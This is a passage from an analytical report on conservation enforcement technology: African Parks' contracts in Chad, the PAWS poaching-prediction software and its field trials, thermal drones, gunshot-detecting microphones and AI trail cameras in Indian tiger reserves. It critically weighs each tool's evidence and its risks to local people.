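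But national law protects people only if they can use it. African Parks notes in its statement on Odzala that the Republic of Congo ranks 122nd of 142 countries in the World Justice Project's rule of law ranking. A Baka villager with a complaint against a guard would therefore have to rely largely on African Parks' own procedures.

### Chad's break with African Parks

Chad is a test of the claim that governments remain in charge. On 6 October 2025 its environment minister, Hassan Bakhit Djamous, wrote to African Parks to end both of its contracts in the country, which covered Zakouma National Park and its surroundings and the Ennedi reserve, as African Parks (2025) confirmed. He had signed a renewal of the Ennedi contract six months earlier, according to an April announcement by African Parks (2025).

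The government cited mistrust, poor cooperation and rising poaching, according to Ecofin Agency's *Citing Mistrust and Poaching, Chad Ends Partnership With Conservation Group African Parks* (2025). The complaint about poaching had some basis, since Zakouma lost two black rhinos that year and hunters killed several giraffes in a neighbouring reserve. African Parks blamed this partly on weapons from the war in Sudan.

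Chad and African Parks reconciled less than two weeks later, according to the BBC's *Chad restores ties with wildlife charity linked to Prince Harry*. They restored the old contracts "with full effect" while negotiating new ones, and African Parks continued to finance the parks, according to MyJoyOnline. Both sides committed to concluding the new agreements in 2026.

Chad's government had the power to end the contracts by letter, but running the parks itself would have been harder. African Parks had 550 employees in the country, and the government would have had to find the money to pay them or replace them. African Parks says that years of community work and local support were critical in changing the government's mind. The minister may also never have meant to run the parks himself, and may have used the letter to get better terms.

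The threat of losing a contract pushes an organisation to address only the problems the government cares about. Chad's published complaint was that African Parks had done too little to stop poaching, not that its rangers had mistreated anyone. An organisation that wanted to avoid another such complaint would have a reason to enforce the rules more strictly.

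## PAWS: software that predicts poaching and plans patrols

A park can also get more enforcement from the rangers it already has by sending them where they are most likely to find signs of poaching. The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) is a machine-learning system that predicts poaching risk and plans patrols. The computer scientist Milind Tambe and his colleagues introduced it in 2014, and Tambe later moved the work from the University of Southern California to Harvard. Rangers have tested it in several parks, mostly against wire snares. The tests give fairly good evidence that PAWS can distinguish risky places from safer ones, but they don't show that it reduces poaching. The calculation it uses to plan patrols also leaves out the people who live nearby.

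### Security games

Tambe had already worked on protecting airports and ports. Los Angeles International Airport began using his software in 2007 to randomise police checkpoints on its six inbound roads, according to *Predictive AI is the newest weapon in the battle* (Ballon, 2019), an article for Tambe's university. The US Coast Guard started using a related program at the Port of Boston in 2011.

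These programs treat security as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it before responding. If the police always check the same road, a smuggler will take another. The police do better by choosing roads at random, favoring the most important ones.

A green security game applies the same idea to wildlife, forests and fisheries. The defenders are rangers and the attackers are poachers, loggers or illegal fishers. Poachers don't always make the choice that would serve them best, so PAWS uses past records to estimate how they behave.

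*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest description of PAWS. It acknowledges funding from the US Army Research Office and says its methods extend to other security problems. The grant is an example of the military partnerships that Lunstrum counts as part of green militarization, although the software is not a weapon and the grant doesn't show that the army had any say in how rangers used it.

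### From ranger logs to a risk map

PAWS starts with the logs that rangers keep in SMART, the Spatial Monitoring and Reporting Tool, which more than 800 protected areas were using by 2019. Xu and colleagues used logs from Murchison Falls and Queen Elizabeth national parks in Uganda and from Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They divided each park into cells of one square kilometre and each year into three-month periods. They connected the rangers' GPS points to estimate patrol effort, the number of kilometres rangers had covered in each cell. Rangers usually record a point only every half hour, so the routes between points are partly guesswork. The guesses are worse in Srepok, where rangers ride motorbikes and are also less likely to spot a snare.

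Each cell has a list of features, such as slope, forest cover, animal density, and distance from rivers, roads, villages and patrol posts. The list also includes patrol effort in the previous period, because earlier patrols may have scared poachers away.

The model is trained on records of whether rangers found signs of poaching in each cell during each period. A snare is proof that someone set one, but rangers who found nothing may have missed a snare that was there, as patrols in Nyungwe usually did. Positive records are also rare, making up 14.3% of the data in Murchison, 4.7% in Queen Elizabeth and only 0.36% in Srepok (155 out of 43,269). A model that predicted no poaching anywhere in Srepok would match more than 99% of the records but wouldn't help rangers find poaching.

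PAWS deals with unreliable negatives by training an ensemble of models on different versions of the data. One version might drop the negatives from cells where rangers covered less than one kilometre, and the next those from cells with less than two. Every version keeps all the positives. The researchers used 20 models for each Ugandan park and 10 for Srepok, and combined them using the weights that predicted best on data they had held back.

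This raised the models' AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, by 0.10 on average. The type of model that performed best overall averaged 0.70 in Murchison, 0.72 in Queen Elizabeth and 0.78 in Srepok. Given one Murchison record with poaching and one without, it would rank the one with poaching as riskier about seven times in ten, which is useful but far from precise. A correct warning also counts as a mistake if rangers failed to find the snare.

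The best-performing models were Gaussian processes, which estimate both the risk in a cell and the uncertainty of that estimate. The uncertainty is greatest where rangers have collected few records from similar places, as in the south-east of Murchison, which has few patrol posts and few large mammals. The researchers also tried measuring uncertainty by the disagreement among decision trees, but this was so closely correlated with the predicted risk (0.98) that it added almost no information.

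### How the planner chooses patrols

The map shows the chance that poaching occurs in a cell and rangers detect it, for a given amount of patrolling. This chance usually rises with patrol effort, but in some cells it soon levels off, and more patrolling there would be wasted.

Xu and colleagues then set up a game between the rangers and one imaginary poacher in each cell, who either sets snares or doesn't. Each patrol has a fixed length, moves between neighbouring cells, and must start and end at a patrol post. The rangers score one point for each attack they detect. An optimisation program searches for the set of patrols with the highest expected score.

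The version that allows for uncertainty gives each cell the utility

U = g − βgν

where g is the predicted chance of detecting poaching, ν is the uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is the planner's caution, also from 0 to 1. At β = 0 the uncertainty has no effect. At β = 1 it counts in full.

In an invented example, cell A has a predicted detection chance of 0.30 but an uncertainty of 0.8, because rangers have hardly been there. Cell B has a lower chance, 0.22, but an uncertainty of only 0.1. With no caution (β = 0), A ranks higher. With full caution (β = 1), A's utility is 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06 and B's is 0.22 − 0.022 = 0.198, so B ranks higher. The ranking changes at a β of about 0.37.

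In the paper's best-known result, Xu and colleagues say that planning with uncertainty increases the detection of snares by 30% on average. They got this figure by scoring both the cautious plan and the ordinary plan with the cautious formula. The cautious plan maximises that formula, so it could not have scored lower. In the same example as before, choosing B more than triples the score at β = 1, but the predicted chance of detecting poaching falls from 0.30 to 0.22. The 30% is therefore a gain within the model, not a measured increase in the snares that rangers found.

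Managers still have good reasons to be cautious. A manager with few rangers may prefer a patrol that is fairly likely to find something over a long trip based on a poor estimate, and rangers who keep finding nothing may lose faith in the software.

Planning exact routes also worked less well in the field than in theory. When Xu and Tambe rode with rangers in Srepok, they learned that patrols rarely kept to one path, because rangers followed clues such as trampled grass. Mongabay reported in 2020 that the route planner was not yet ready for release. *AI for Social Impact* (2020), an overview by the designers, credits the planner with the success of a test in Malaysia, where patrols found several signs of people and animals. Those finds don't show that the planner's routes were better than the ones rangers would have chosen.

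### The field tests

The first test of the predictions took place in Queen Elizabeth National Park, where rangers visited two areas the model had marked as hotspots. The test had no control group, and Xu and colleagues call the results inconclusive. In a second test there, which lasted eight months, rangers went to 27 areas with either high or low predicted risk. The results were more convincing, but only 9% of the areas were high-risk.

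The next tests, in Murchison Falls and Srepok, were better designed. The researchers chose places that rangers had rarely patrolled, so that the model couldn't succeed just by predicting well-known hotspots. They also didn't tell the rangers which places were high, medium or low risk. The table gives results for both Murchison trials and the first Srepok trial, with patrol effort per cell calculated from the published totals.

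| Trial | Predicted risk | Cells patrolled | Cells with poaching found | Share | Kilometres per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison, Nov–Dec 2017 | High | 18 | 6 | 33% | 4.0 |
| | Medium | 21 | 5 | 24% | 1.5 |
| | Low | 10 | 2 | 20% | 1.3 |
| Murchison, Jan–Mar 2018 | High | 36 | 17 | 47% | 5.5 |
| | Medium | 34 | 7 | 21% | 2.5 |
| | Low | 13 | 1 | 8% | 3.5 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | High | 42 | 14 | 33% | 2.5 |
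| | Medium | 40 | 5 | 13% | 2.8 |
| | Low | 36 | 0 | 0% | 2.3 |

In Srepok's second trial, in February and March 2019, rangers found poaching in 7 of 22 high-risk cells, 2 of 25 medium-risk cells and no low-risk ones. The p-value, the probability of differences at least this large if the risk groups were really alike, was 0.0105 for Murchison and 0.023 and 0.007 for the two Srepok trials. All three are below the usual threshold of 0.05.

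The Murchison result is weaker than it looks, because rangers put about twice as much effort into each high-risk cell as into the others, and more searching finds more snares. Per kilometre, rangers found slightly more cells with poaching in the medium-risk group than in the high-risk group over the five months (about 10 per 100 kilometres against 9). That comparison is slightly biased against the model, since a cell counts only once however many snares it contains, but some of the difference between the groups must come from the extra searching.

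Xu and colleagues see the extra effort as a good sign, because rangers who didn't know the predictions seem to have agreed with them. That interpretation may be right, but rangers gain less from using the model the more closely its predictions match what they already know.

The Srepok trial is much better evidence, because rangers spent similar effort in all three groups and still found nothing in the low-risk cells. The p-values probably overstate the certainty, because the cells were not independent. They came from only 15 blocks of nine square kilometres, and one poacher could have laid snares across several neighbouring cells. Even so, the two trials support the same conclusion, and a manager could reasonably use such a map to decide where to patrol less.

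Rangers in Srepok reportedly removed over 1,000 snares in a single month of the PAWS trial, compared with a typical 200 or 300. The trial had no control group for this comparison. It took place in the dry season, when rangers can cross rivers that are impassable for much of the year, and the sanctuary had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016. Xu and colleagues had themselves criticised the first Queen Elizabeth test for comparing finds with historical averages.

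They also report that rangers found poaching in 32 cells during that month, but the table has only 19 such cells for the whole trial. So at least 13 of the 32 must have been outside the blocks chosen for the test, and some of the 1,000 snares presumably came from those cells.

The size of the claimed increase also varies. Srepok's law-enforcement adviser told Ballon that the number of snares had more than doubled, while Tambe told Mongabay that rangers had reported finding between 5 and 20 times as many. Nobody can say how many of the 1,000 snares removed were found with the help of PAWS, though removing them is good for the animals regardless.

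### What the score leaves out

The score in the patrol game measures detected attacks rather than animals saved. A cell with one snare counts the same as a cell with fifty, and a snare that might catch a leopard counts no more than one that might catch a wild pig. In a later talk, Xu proposed giving priority to more vulnerable species.

The score also doesn't count poaching that patrols deter. If patrols deterred every poacher, rangers would detect nothing and score zero. This omission is serious because rangers miss most snares, so much of the benefit of patrols may have to come from deterrence.

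In *Game Theory on the Ground*, Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020) used records from the two Ugandan parks to test whether patrols deter poaching. They estimated how the chance of finding poaching in a cell depended on past patrols, after allowing for current patrol effort. One standard deviation more patrolling in a year reduced the odds of finding poaching the next year by about a quarter. But the odds rose when rangers had found more poaching in neighbouring cells, and the researchers concluded that poachers had moved to an adjacent cell.

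The evidence that poachers move elsewhere is weaker than the evidence that patrols deter them. If poachers favour the same valley every year, finds in one cell will predict finds in neighbouring cells even if nobody has moved. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021), from the same research group, measured patrols in neighbouring cells instead and got a similar result, which makes movement more plausible. Xu told Mongabay that pushing poachers out of the most important areas might be worth some losses nearby. It is unclear how many poachers gave up. In her CV, Xu (2025) lists a new study of the causal effect of patrols on deterrence as under review.

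The score does not account for harm to people, such as rangers stopping a villager who has done nothing wrong or a patrol ending in a gunfight. If two routes have the same predicted detections, the planner rates them equally, even if one runs through empty forest and the other passes people gathering firewood. A manager can reject a route for such reasons, but the software gives no warning. Adding a penalty for wrongful stops would be mathematically easy, but getting the data would be harder because rangers are unlikely to log their own mistakes.

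One defence of PAWS is that it mostly leads rangers to unattended wire snares, and removing these is a far gentler way to protect animals than waiting in ambush for a hunter at Kaziranga. Rangers in Queen Elizabeth recorded 2,063 observations of poaching between 2010 and 2016, but only 111 were sightings of poachers, and 54 of those ended in arrests or fines. Rare encounters can still be deadly. A WWF official told Ballon that poachers had killed four Cambodian rangers in 2018 and ten over five years.

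Removing snares can also deprive people of food and income. Connected Conservation Foundation's *Predicting snaring hotspots in Murchison Falls, Uganda* describes the people who set them as mostly subsistence hunters. Their snares, up to 4.58 per square kilometre, also maim lions, giraffes and elephants, so leaving them in place would be cruel and bad for conservation. Laure Joanny, who studies law-enforcement technology in conservation, told Mongabay in 2020 that some people poach to protest against local rules. She worried that PAWS would draw money and attention away from addressing the reasons people poach, and that rangers might take it to mean their employers didn't trust their judgement.

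Some of the researchers have started to measure what residents lose. Emogor (2025), in *How can we … use machine learning to enhance anti-poaching measures?*, describes a project with Tambe that has given GPS units to 120 hunters in Nigeria. The researchers want to see how hunters respond to rangers in Cross River National Park. They also want to estimate how much meat and income people would lose if patrols improved, and tell policymakers. Emogor argues that deterring poaching would spare families the cost and distress of an arrest. The GPS data could also help the authorities catch the hunters who supplied it, so the project's fairness depends heavily on who can see it.

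### Bias in patrol data and the comparison with predictive policing

Patrol records are biased because rangers find poaching only where they go. Suppose two cells each contain snares half the time. Rangers patrol the first heavily and find snares in 60% of the periods when snares are present, but they rarely visit the second and find them in only 10%. The records will show poaching in the first cell in 30% of all periods and in the second in 5%. A model that treated the records as complete would rate the first cell six times as risky. Rangers would then patrol the first even more and learn even less about the second.

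Predictive policing in cities has the same problem. Police forces use records of past crime to forecast where crime will happen, and critics object that those records partly reflect where officers were looking. If officers follow the forecasts, they record more offences in the same districts, which seems to confirm the forecasts.

Park data are better than police data in one way, because a snare is physical evidence of a crime, whereas a police record of a minor offence may depend on whether an officer chose to stop someone. PAWS also predicts risk for places rather than scoring named people. A biased map will therefore mostly waste patrols and miss snares elsewhere, which harms animals more than residents.

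But parks get less information from outside their own patrols than city police do. People in a city can report a burglary even if no officer was nearby. Snaring has no human victim to report it, so PAWS depends almost entirely on what rangers record.

The comparison is closer when the software predicts offences where rangers may find people rather than wire snares. In Belize's Rio Bravo reserve, where nobody uses snares and the main offences are illegal logging and hunting with guns, Xu and her colleague Sonja Johnson-Yu showed managers how to focus the predictions on a particular offence. A patrol there is more likely to meet a person. If rangers know they are in a high-risk cell, they may be quicker to suspect whoever they find, much as officials at Kaziranga assumed that anyone inside the park had come for a rhino. The field tests can't show whether this happens, because the rangers didn't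 know the risk levels.

One remedy the designers have proposed is to drop records of no poaching from lightly patrolled cells, so that the model doesn't treat those cells as safe. This can also bias the model the other way, because the few lightly patrolled cells left in the data are all ones where patrols found poaching. Collecting new data is a better remedy. In the same talk, Xu described a "dual mandate" for parks with few records, where patrols should look for poaching and also explore poorly known areas to improve the model.

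The dual mandate conflicts with the cautious formula. A high β keeps rangers away from the uncertain cells they would need to visit to correct the bias. Xu and colleagues recognise that a manager could instead use the uncertainty map to seek out such places. A park could reserve a fixed share of its patrols for this, and accept that rangers on them would often find nothing. But this would only improve the data on snares, and the model would still have no data on how patrols affect the people they meet.

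### Deployment and newer models

In 2019, SMART's chief technology officer predicted that PAWS could reach about 100 sites by early 2020 and 300 to 600 by the end of that year, according to Ballon. *Computer conservation*, from Harvard's engineering school, quotes Tambe as saying that the software was available to hundreds of national parks worldwide.

But a park where PAWS is available may not be using it. Xu (2022) named eleven parks in a presentation, from Sapo in Liberia to Rio Bravo. When researchers visited Rio Bravo in August 2022, SMART was still offering PAWS as a beta (test) version with its SMART 7 software. These sources show a few well-documented trials and wide access to a test version, but not routine use in hundreds of parks. Mongabay's *Flagship conservation platforms SMART and EarthRanger join forces in new tech partnership* (2026) reports that SMART is also merging with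 EarthRanger, a live-mapping system. Any future version of PAWS will therefore probably have to work on the combined platform.

The research has moved on to generative models, the family of methods behind AI image generators. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) uses one to simulate how poachers might behave, and looks for patrols that work well across a range of possible behaviour. The method doesn't account for snares that rangers miss.

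*Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses that problem with WildFlow, a model that, like the one in the Nyungwe study, estimates separately how likely poaching is and how likely a visit is to detect it. Suppose there is a 50% chance of snares in a cell, and a visit finds them 10% of the time when they are there. Three visits would all miss snares that are present about 73% of the time, so after three empty visits the estimated chance of snares should fall only to about 42%. The older approach would either label the cell free of poaching or discard the record.

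WildFlow starts with a risk map from a simple statistical model and adjusts it using learned relationships between the risks in neighbouring cells. On past data, it beat the best competing method by 7.0% in Murchison and 10.2% in Queen Elizabeth on a measure of how well a model identifies the rare cells where rangers find poaching. The scores were still low, rising from 0.384 to 0.411 in Murchison, where 1 is perfect. The researchers tested it mainly in areas with a history of poaching, so the results are weak evidence of how well it works in places rangers seldom visit. The simple model often matched or beat the neural networks, which the researchers attributed to small and noisy datasets.

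In a separate project at Murchison, the University of Cumbria and its partners are using satellite images to find the palms and acacia thickets where poachers tend to anchor snares. Connected Conservation Foundation, which supports the project, says EarthRanger software will use the predictions to guide patrols.

Kong and colleagues planned new field trials in Murchison and Cross River, and said they would add WildFlow to SMART only if the results were conclusive. Rangers would again not know the risk levels. This time the researchers would keep patrol effort similar across the groups, which would fix the main weakness of the earlier Murchison test. They planned to judge the model by snares found per kilometre and by whether high-risk areas yielded more finds. To learn whether the model reduces poaching, they would also need comparable areas where rangers patrolled without it, and a count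 of the snares or animals left at the end.

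## Drones and gunshot microphones: finding people in large parks

PAWS predicts which square kilometres are likely to contain snares over the next few months. A drone with a heat camera can show rangers where a person is standing now, and a network of microphones could in principle locate a shooter within a minute or so of a gunshot. Parks want these devices because they have so few rangers. According to *AI for Social Impact*, 60 rangers were at one point patrolling almost 4,000 square kilometres at Murchison Falls, or one for every 65 square kilometres. The camera detects only a warm body and the microphones only a loud bang, so someone has to decide whether either indicates poaching before armed rangers set off.

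### How a thermal drone finds a person at night

A thermal camera records infrared light, which all objects give off and warm objects give off more strongly. It works in complete darkness, and a person who is warmer than the ground appears as a bright patch against a grey background. *Adapting astronomical source detection software to help detect animals in thermal images* (2017) explains that the method works best in cold, dry conditions and loses its advantage as heat and humidity rise. Leaves also hide people from the camera, so the method suits open savanna better than rainforest.

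*SPOT Poachers in Action* (Bondi, Fang and colleagues, 2018) describes how crews from Air Shepherd, a conservation programme, flew fixed-wing drones in Malawi and Zimbabwe. Each drone followed a pre-programmed route over likely poaching spots and sent back live video by radio. If the operators saw someone, they took manual control, followed the suspect and guided rangers to the location. Sometimes the rangers were waiting in the crew's van. The drone could fly for five hours on one battery, while small multi-rotor drones usually stay up for less than an hour. Covering a twelve-hour night still took at least three flights.

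People who watch grey video all night get tired and miss things. Bondi's team built SPOT, the Systematic Poacher Detector, to do some of the watching. It analyses each video frame separately, using a neural network to find and classify regions that might contain something of interest, and draws a box around each detection on the operator's screen. Students labelled 70 videos to train it. A laptop with a graphics processor took about 0.4 seconds to process each frame, which is slower than the video but fast enough to follow someone on foot.

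The hardest problem is the size of the parks. If a drone's camera records an image 640 pixels wide and films a strip 200 metres across, each metre gets about three pixels, and a standing person seen at an angle is at most five or six pixels tall. Flying at half the height would double the person's height in pixels but halve the width of the strip, so the drone would search half as much ground on one battery.

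In a 30-minute test at a training site in South Africa, 42% of SPOT's detections of people were correct (its precision), and it found 37% of the people it should have found (its recall). An expert using the older software achieved 6% precision and 28% recall. These figures count individual frames, so SPOT could miss someone in one frame and find them in the next. But it found nobody in the laboratory video with the smallest human figures, and less than 2% of the people in the one with the largest.

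SPOT had two categories, "animal" and "poacher", so it would label a herder looking for a lost cow, or a ranger who had strayed from his route, as a poacher. Human operators can't do much better with a patch a few pixels high, although they may know where rangers are or notice that someone is driving cattle. The label could still influence them, and it would make it harder to question the assumption, already common at Kaziranga, that every intruder is a poacher.

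### What parks use drones for now

Thermal drones have since become ordinary equipment. Rangers in Kenya's Maasai Mara have three Chinese-made drones, one with a thermal camera, according to Xinhua's *Drones, cameras sharpen wildlife protection in Kenya's Maasai Mara* (2026). If suspects run, the operator can follow them and relay their position to rangers on the ground. Daily Maverick's *How South Africans are using high-tech to rewrite the rules* (2026) reports that anti-poaching teams at Hluhluwe-iMfolozi use drones, AI and thermal cameras to find and confront armed poachers in the dark. The Indian state of Rajasthan has installed five drones and 56 fixed surveillance systems in its reserves, and The Pioneer's *Rajasthan to use AI surveillance system in wildlife sanctuaries* (2026) says that officials will get immediate alerts of suspicious activity. The system can recognise people and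 vehicles, but this does not establish that someone is a poacher.

The best defence of this equipment comes from Johan Jooste, who commanded Kruger's rangers. He told Ngwenya (2026), in *When saving rhinos means watching people*, that the purpose of surveillance and early warning was "to avoid unexpected contact and exchange of fire". This is plausible, because rangers who know that three men are ahead can wait for help and choose where to make the arrest, whereas rangers who stumble on them in long grass may have to shoot. But a drone also leads rangers to people they would otherwise never have met, so it could make each encounter safer and still increase the number of people hurt. To settle this, parks would need to publish how many drone pursuits end in an arrest, a shooting or the discovery that the suspect had done nothing wrong.

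Many drone flights have purposes other than pursuing people. In Tanzania, the Kazi ya Tembo project uses propeller noise to herd elephants away from farms, and Daily Maverick reports more than 1,600 successful interventions in a year. In November 2026 Kruger announced a drone survey of a million hectares, about half the park, which should produce 50 to 60 million images. According to SAnews' *Kruger National Park embarks on ecological aerial survey using UAVs and AI* (2026), software will identify and count more than 50 species in the images.

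Bondi and colleagues trained one version of SPOT to find poachers and another to find animals, so a crew could choose between them before a flight. A park that buys a drone to count rhinos can therefore start using it to follow people by changing the software.

### Drones that bluff

A drone can also scare a poacher away without a ranger arriving. If it turns on its lights, the poacher may conclude that rangers are close, though often they aren't. *To Signal or Not To Signal* (Bondi, Oh and colleagues, 2020) works out how a drone could exploit this by sometimes signalling when no rangers are near.

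The bluff works only if a poacher who sees the lights would do better to leave. In an invented example, he gains 1 if he kills an animal and escapes, and loses 2 if rangers catch him. Rangers are close enough to catch him in 20% of his encounters with a drone. The drone always turns on its lights in those cases, and also in a fraction b of the other 80%. If he ignored the lights every time he saw them, his average gain per encounter would be

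(0.8 × b × 1) − (0.2 × 2)

This is negative as long as b is below 0.5, so the drone can bluff by turning on its lights in just under half of the cases when no ranger is near. The poacher then sees lights in almost 60% of encounters and leaves, even though a ranger is near in only about a third of those cases. A drone that turned on its lights only when a ranger was near would scare him off in just 20% of encounters. But if the drone turned on its lights every time, he would stay, because ignoring them would bring him an average gain of 0.4.

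The full model allows for the possibility that the camera may miss the poacher or that trees may hide the lights from him. A poacher doesn't know whether the camera has found him, so the drone can also turn on its lights when it has detected nobody. Bondi told Harvard's engineering school that the team had turned its uncertainties into an advantage.

The researchers tested the method in simulations. As the share of poachers the camera missed rose from zero to 90%, the defenders' expected score fell by 12% if their plan allowed for misses and by 210% if it didn't. In a simulation based on a real park, with three drones, one patroller and a 30% miss rate, planning as though the camera never missed was worse than having no drones.

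These results assume that poachers know how often the drones bluff and use that to calculate their chances. Real poachers would have to learn this from experience, and a few who ignored the lights and got away might persuade others to do the same. The model's main omission is people who aren't poachers. The researchers left out false detections because a person watching the video could partly correct them. As with PAWS, the score does not count the harm of frightening a herder, who may look guilty to the crew if he runs from the drone's light.

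### How microphones locate a gunshot

Sound travels through forest that hides people from a drone. Conservationists fix recorders high in the trees, where hunters are unlikely to notice them, and use software to search the recordings. The software typically turns each sound into a spectrogram, which shows how loud each pitch is from moment to moment. A gunshot appears as a sudden spike that fades as the echoes die away, whereas thunder builds more gradually.

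One microphone can show only that a gun was fired somewhere within range. Locating the shot takes several, because the method compares when the sound reaches each one. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so if microphone A records a shot half a second before microphone B, the gun was about 170 metres closer to A. The places that fit this difference form a curve on a map. A third microphone gives a second curve, and the gun was where the two cross. The microphones' clocks must agree closely, because an error of a tenth of a second changes the calculated difference in distance by 34 metres. All three microphones must also be near enough to pick up the same shot.

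### What the recorders found in Cameroon and Congo

The best-known study of this kind took place in Korup National Park in Cameroon, close to the Nigerian border. *Passive acoustic monitoring as a law enforcement tool for Afrotropical rainforests* (Astaras, Linder and colleagues, 2017) presented the method as a way to help park managers plan patrols. Mongabay (2016) reports that twelve recorders ran day and night for more than two years and collected over 200,000 hours of sound. Each could pick up a gunshot from 1.2 kilometres away, and together they covered 54 square kilometres. That is the combined area of twelve circles of that radius with no overlap, so the recorders could count shots but generally could not locate them by comparing when the sound reached different recorders.

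Hunters fired most often early in the week, to have meat ready for Saturday markets. Shooting also peaked in the dry season, from November to March, and before major holidays. Joshua Linder, one of the researchers, said managers hadn't known any of this before.

The park then tried to reduce the shooting with more patrols. From November 2015 to February 2016, two teams of six guards took turns in the area, and patrol effort rose more than fivefold. They also went out at night, when hunters had fired two-thirds of the shots. The recorders picked up 766 gunshots, 15% more than in the same months two years earlier and 21% more than the year before. The conservation organisation WCS describes the increase in patrols as a failure, though managers who measured only the distance their guards walked would have thought it a success. Shooting did fall sharply in January and February, so hunters may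 just have been slow to react, and there was no similar area without extra patrols for comparison.

They responded by retraining the guards and offering them bonuses for arrests. The researchers suggested also rewarding guards when gunshots became less frequent. That would be a better incentive, because a guard paid only for arrests earns nothing by persuading a hunter to stay home and has a reason to arrest people on weak evidence. Civil unrest and then an armed insurgency in the region delayed the plans.

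The Elephant Listening Project at Cornell University does similar work on a larger scale. *Early detection of human impacts using acoustic monitoring* (Wrege, Bambi and colleagues, 2024) describes a grid of 50 recorders spread over 1,250 square kilometres of forest in and around Nouabalé-Ndoki National Park in the Republic of Congo. In about three and a half years, they recorded only 319 gunshots, in 86 incidents. These figures are a sample, because the recorders covered about 18% of the area if shots carried as far as they did in Korup.

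The recorders also picked up the elephants' low rumbles, which showed when they were active. Elephants in undisturbed forest called about equally by day and by night, but those near logging, or in places poachers could easily reach, called more at night. In some places they kept calling more at night for years after logging had ended. Managers can therefore detect a threat from a change in the elephants' routine long before a census shows numbers falling.

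In both studies the recorders stored sound for months before anyone heard it. Staff in Congo collected the recordings about every four months, and an analyst then checked every possible gunshot by hand. A false alarm from the software took up a little of the analyst's time. Nobody went into the forest to look for a particular hunter, because the hunter would have left long before.

### Why most live alerts could be false

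A live system would have to make decisions within minutes, and gunshots are so rare that most alerts from even a very accurate classifier would be false. Suppose the microphones in a park pick up 100,000 candidate sounds a day, only one of which is a shot, and the classifier detects 80% of shots and mistakes 0.1% of other sounds for one. It would produce about 100 false alerts a day and, on average, 0.8 true ones, so less than 1% of alerts would be gunshots. For even half the alerts to be true, the classifier could mistake only about one in 125,000 other sounds for a shot.

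The same classifier would look excellent in a test where gunshots were common. The table also shows what would happen if the system sent an alert only when two microphones detected a gunshot, assuming their errors are independent.

| Setting | Sounds | Real shots | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set with many shots | 10,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 9 | 99% |
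| Forest, one microphone | 100,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 100 | 0.8% |
| Forest, two must agree | 100,000 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.1 | 86% |

The last row is too optimistic, because a falling tree or a clap of thunder can cause a false detection at both microphones at once. It also requires recorders much closer together than those in Congo, which averaged 5.5 kilometres apart. A park would need many more, each with its own power supply and a way to send data from under the canopy.

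Real detectors have had the same trouble. On recordings from Cameroon, the Elephant Listening Project's older software found 87% of gunshots, but only about one detection in twelve was correct, according to Scientific American's *17-year-old cracks the code on poacher tracking*. Breaking branches, raindrops and some monkeys sound much like guns. Naveen Dhar, a high-school student working with the Cornell group, built a small neural network that found 82% of the shots, and 87% of its detections were correct. The share of correct detections would be lower in use if gunshots made up more of the test recordings than they do of an ordinary day in the forest.

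Dhar's proposed system would also check recordings from different microphones against one another at a central hub, which would locate the gunshot and send rangers the coordinates. In December 2025 the Acoustical Society of America (2025) described the system as still under development, with field tests to come.

### Sending armed rangers to an alert

Dhar points out that with 100 false alerts a day, rangers would soon stop responding. That would be bad for wildlife, but responding to every alert could be worse for people. Most false alerts would lead to a broken branch with nobody near it. If one in fifty led to someone gathering firewood or fishing, rangers would meet an average of two such people a day and at most 0.8 hunters. They would arrive believing that the person in front of them had just fired a gun. Where guards have legal protection to shoot, as in Assam, anyone shot by mistake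 would have little chance of redress.

Even a correct alert doesn't show whether the shot came from a trafficker or a villager hunting for food, and in parks such as Odzala some hunting is legal in the outer zones. Daniela Hedwig, who directs the Elephant Listening Project, told Scientific American that the vast majority of people who hunt in national parks are trying to feed their families. She still expects live alerts to make patrols safer by reducing dangerous encounters, and thinks acoustic monitoring will be common in tropical forests within a few years.

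Whether she is right about safety will depend partly on how managers set the system. Dhar says that his network could reach nearly 100% precision if it ignored the faintest shots, some of which come from about three kilometres away. Rangers on foot would seldom reach those hunters in time anyway, so an armed force would lose little by ignoring those shots. A person could also listen to each recording before rangers set off. The faint shots would still be useful in the monthly count, where a mistake doesn't put anyone in danger.

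## Similipal and Corbett: cameras that lead to arrests and cameras that watch women

Microphones that alert rangers to gunshots in real time are still experimental, but cameras that alert them to people in real time are already in daily use. In August 2026, Similipal Tiger Reserve in the eastern Indian state of Odisha was planning to add more than 500 AI cameras to its existing ones, according to OrissaPOST's *500 more AI cams in STR for wildlife protection* (2026). Officials there credit the cameras with well over a hundred arrests. At Corbett Tiger Reserve in northern India, women have described how rangers and local men used ordinary wildlife cameras and drones to watch and frighten them.

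### How a hidden camera sends an alert

Similipal's best-known cameras run TrailGuard AI, a system from Nightjar, an offshoot of the American conservation group RESOLVE. Dertien, Negi and colleagues (2023) describe how it works in *Mitigating human–wildlife conflict and monitoring endangered tigers*. Several of them work for RESOLVE, and one invented the device.

The camera is about the size of a marker pen. Rangers fix it to a tree above eye level, a few metres back from a trail, and point it downwards. A cable connects it to a battery and transmitter the size of a small notepad, which they hide higher up the tree or behind it.

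The system stays almost entirely switched off until a sensor detects movement. It then takes four images, and a neural network on a chip in the camera checks them for people, vehicles or particular animals. If the confidence score for a match is high enough, the camera sends a photograph over the mobile network. In the first Indian trial, alerts reached officials' phones 30 to 42 seconds after detection. Without a mobile signal, the camera can relay the picture by long-range radio, which takes three to ten minutes.

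Classifying images inside the camera saves power, because sending a picture uses far more energy than analysing one. It also spares rangers hundreds of pictures of moving leaves. The Hindu's *AI-fit cameras in Similipal Tiger Reserve send poaching plummeting* reported in February 2025 that the reserve's photographs appear on a large screen in a control room, and that staff pass the information to rangers by radio and WhatsApp.

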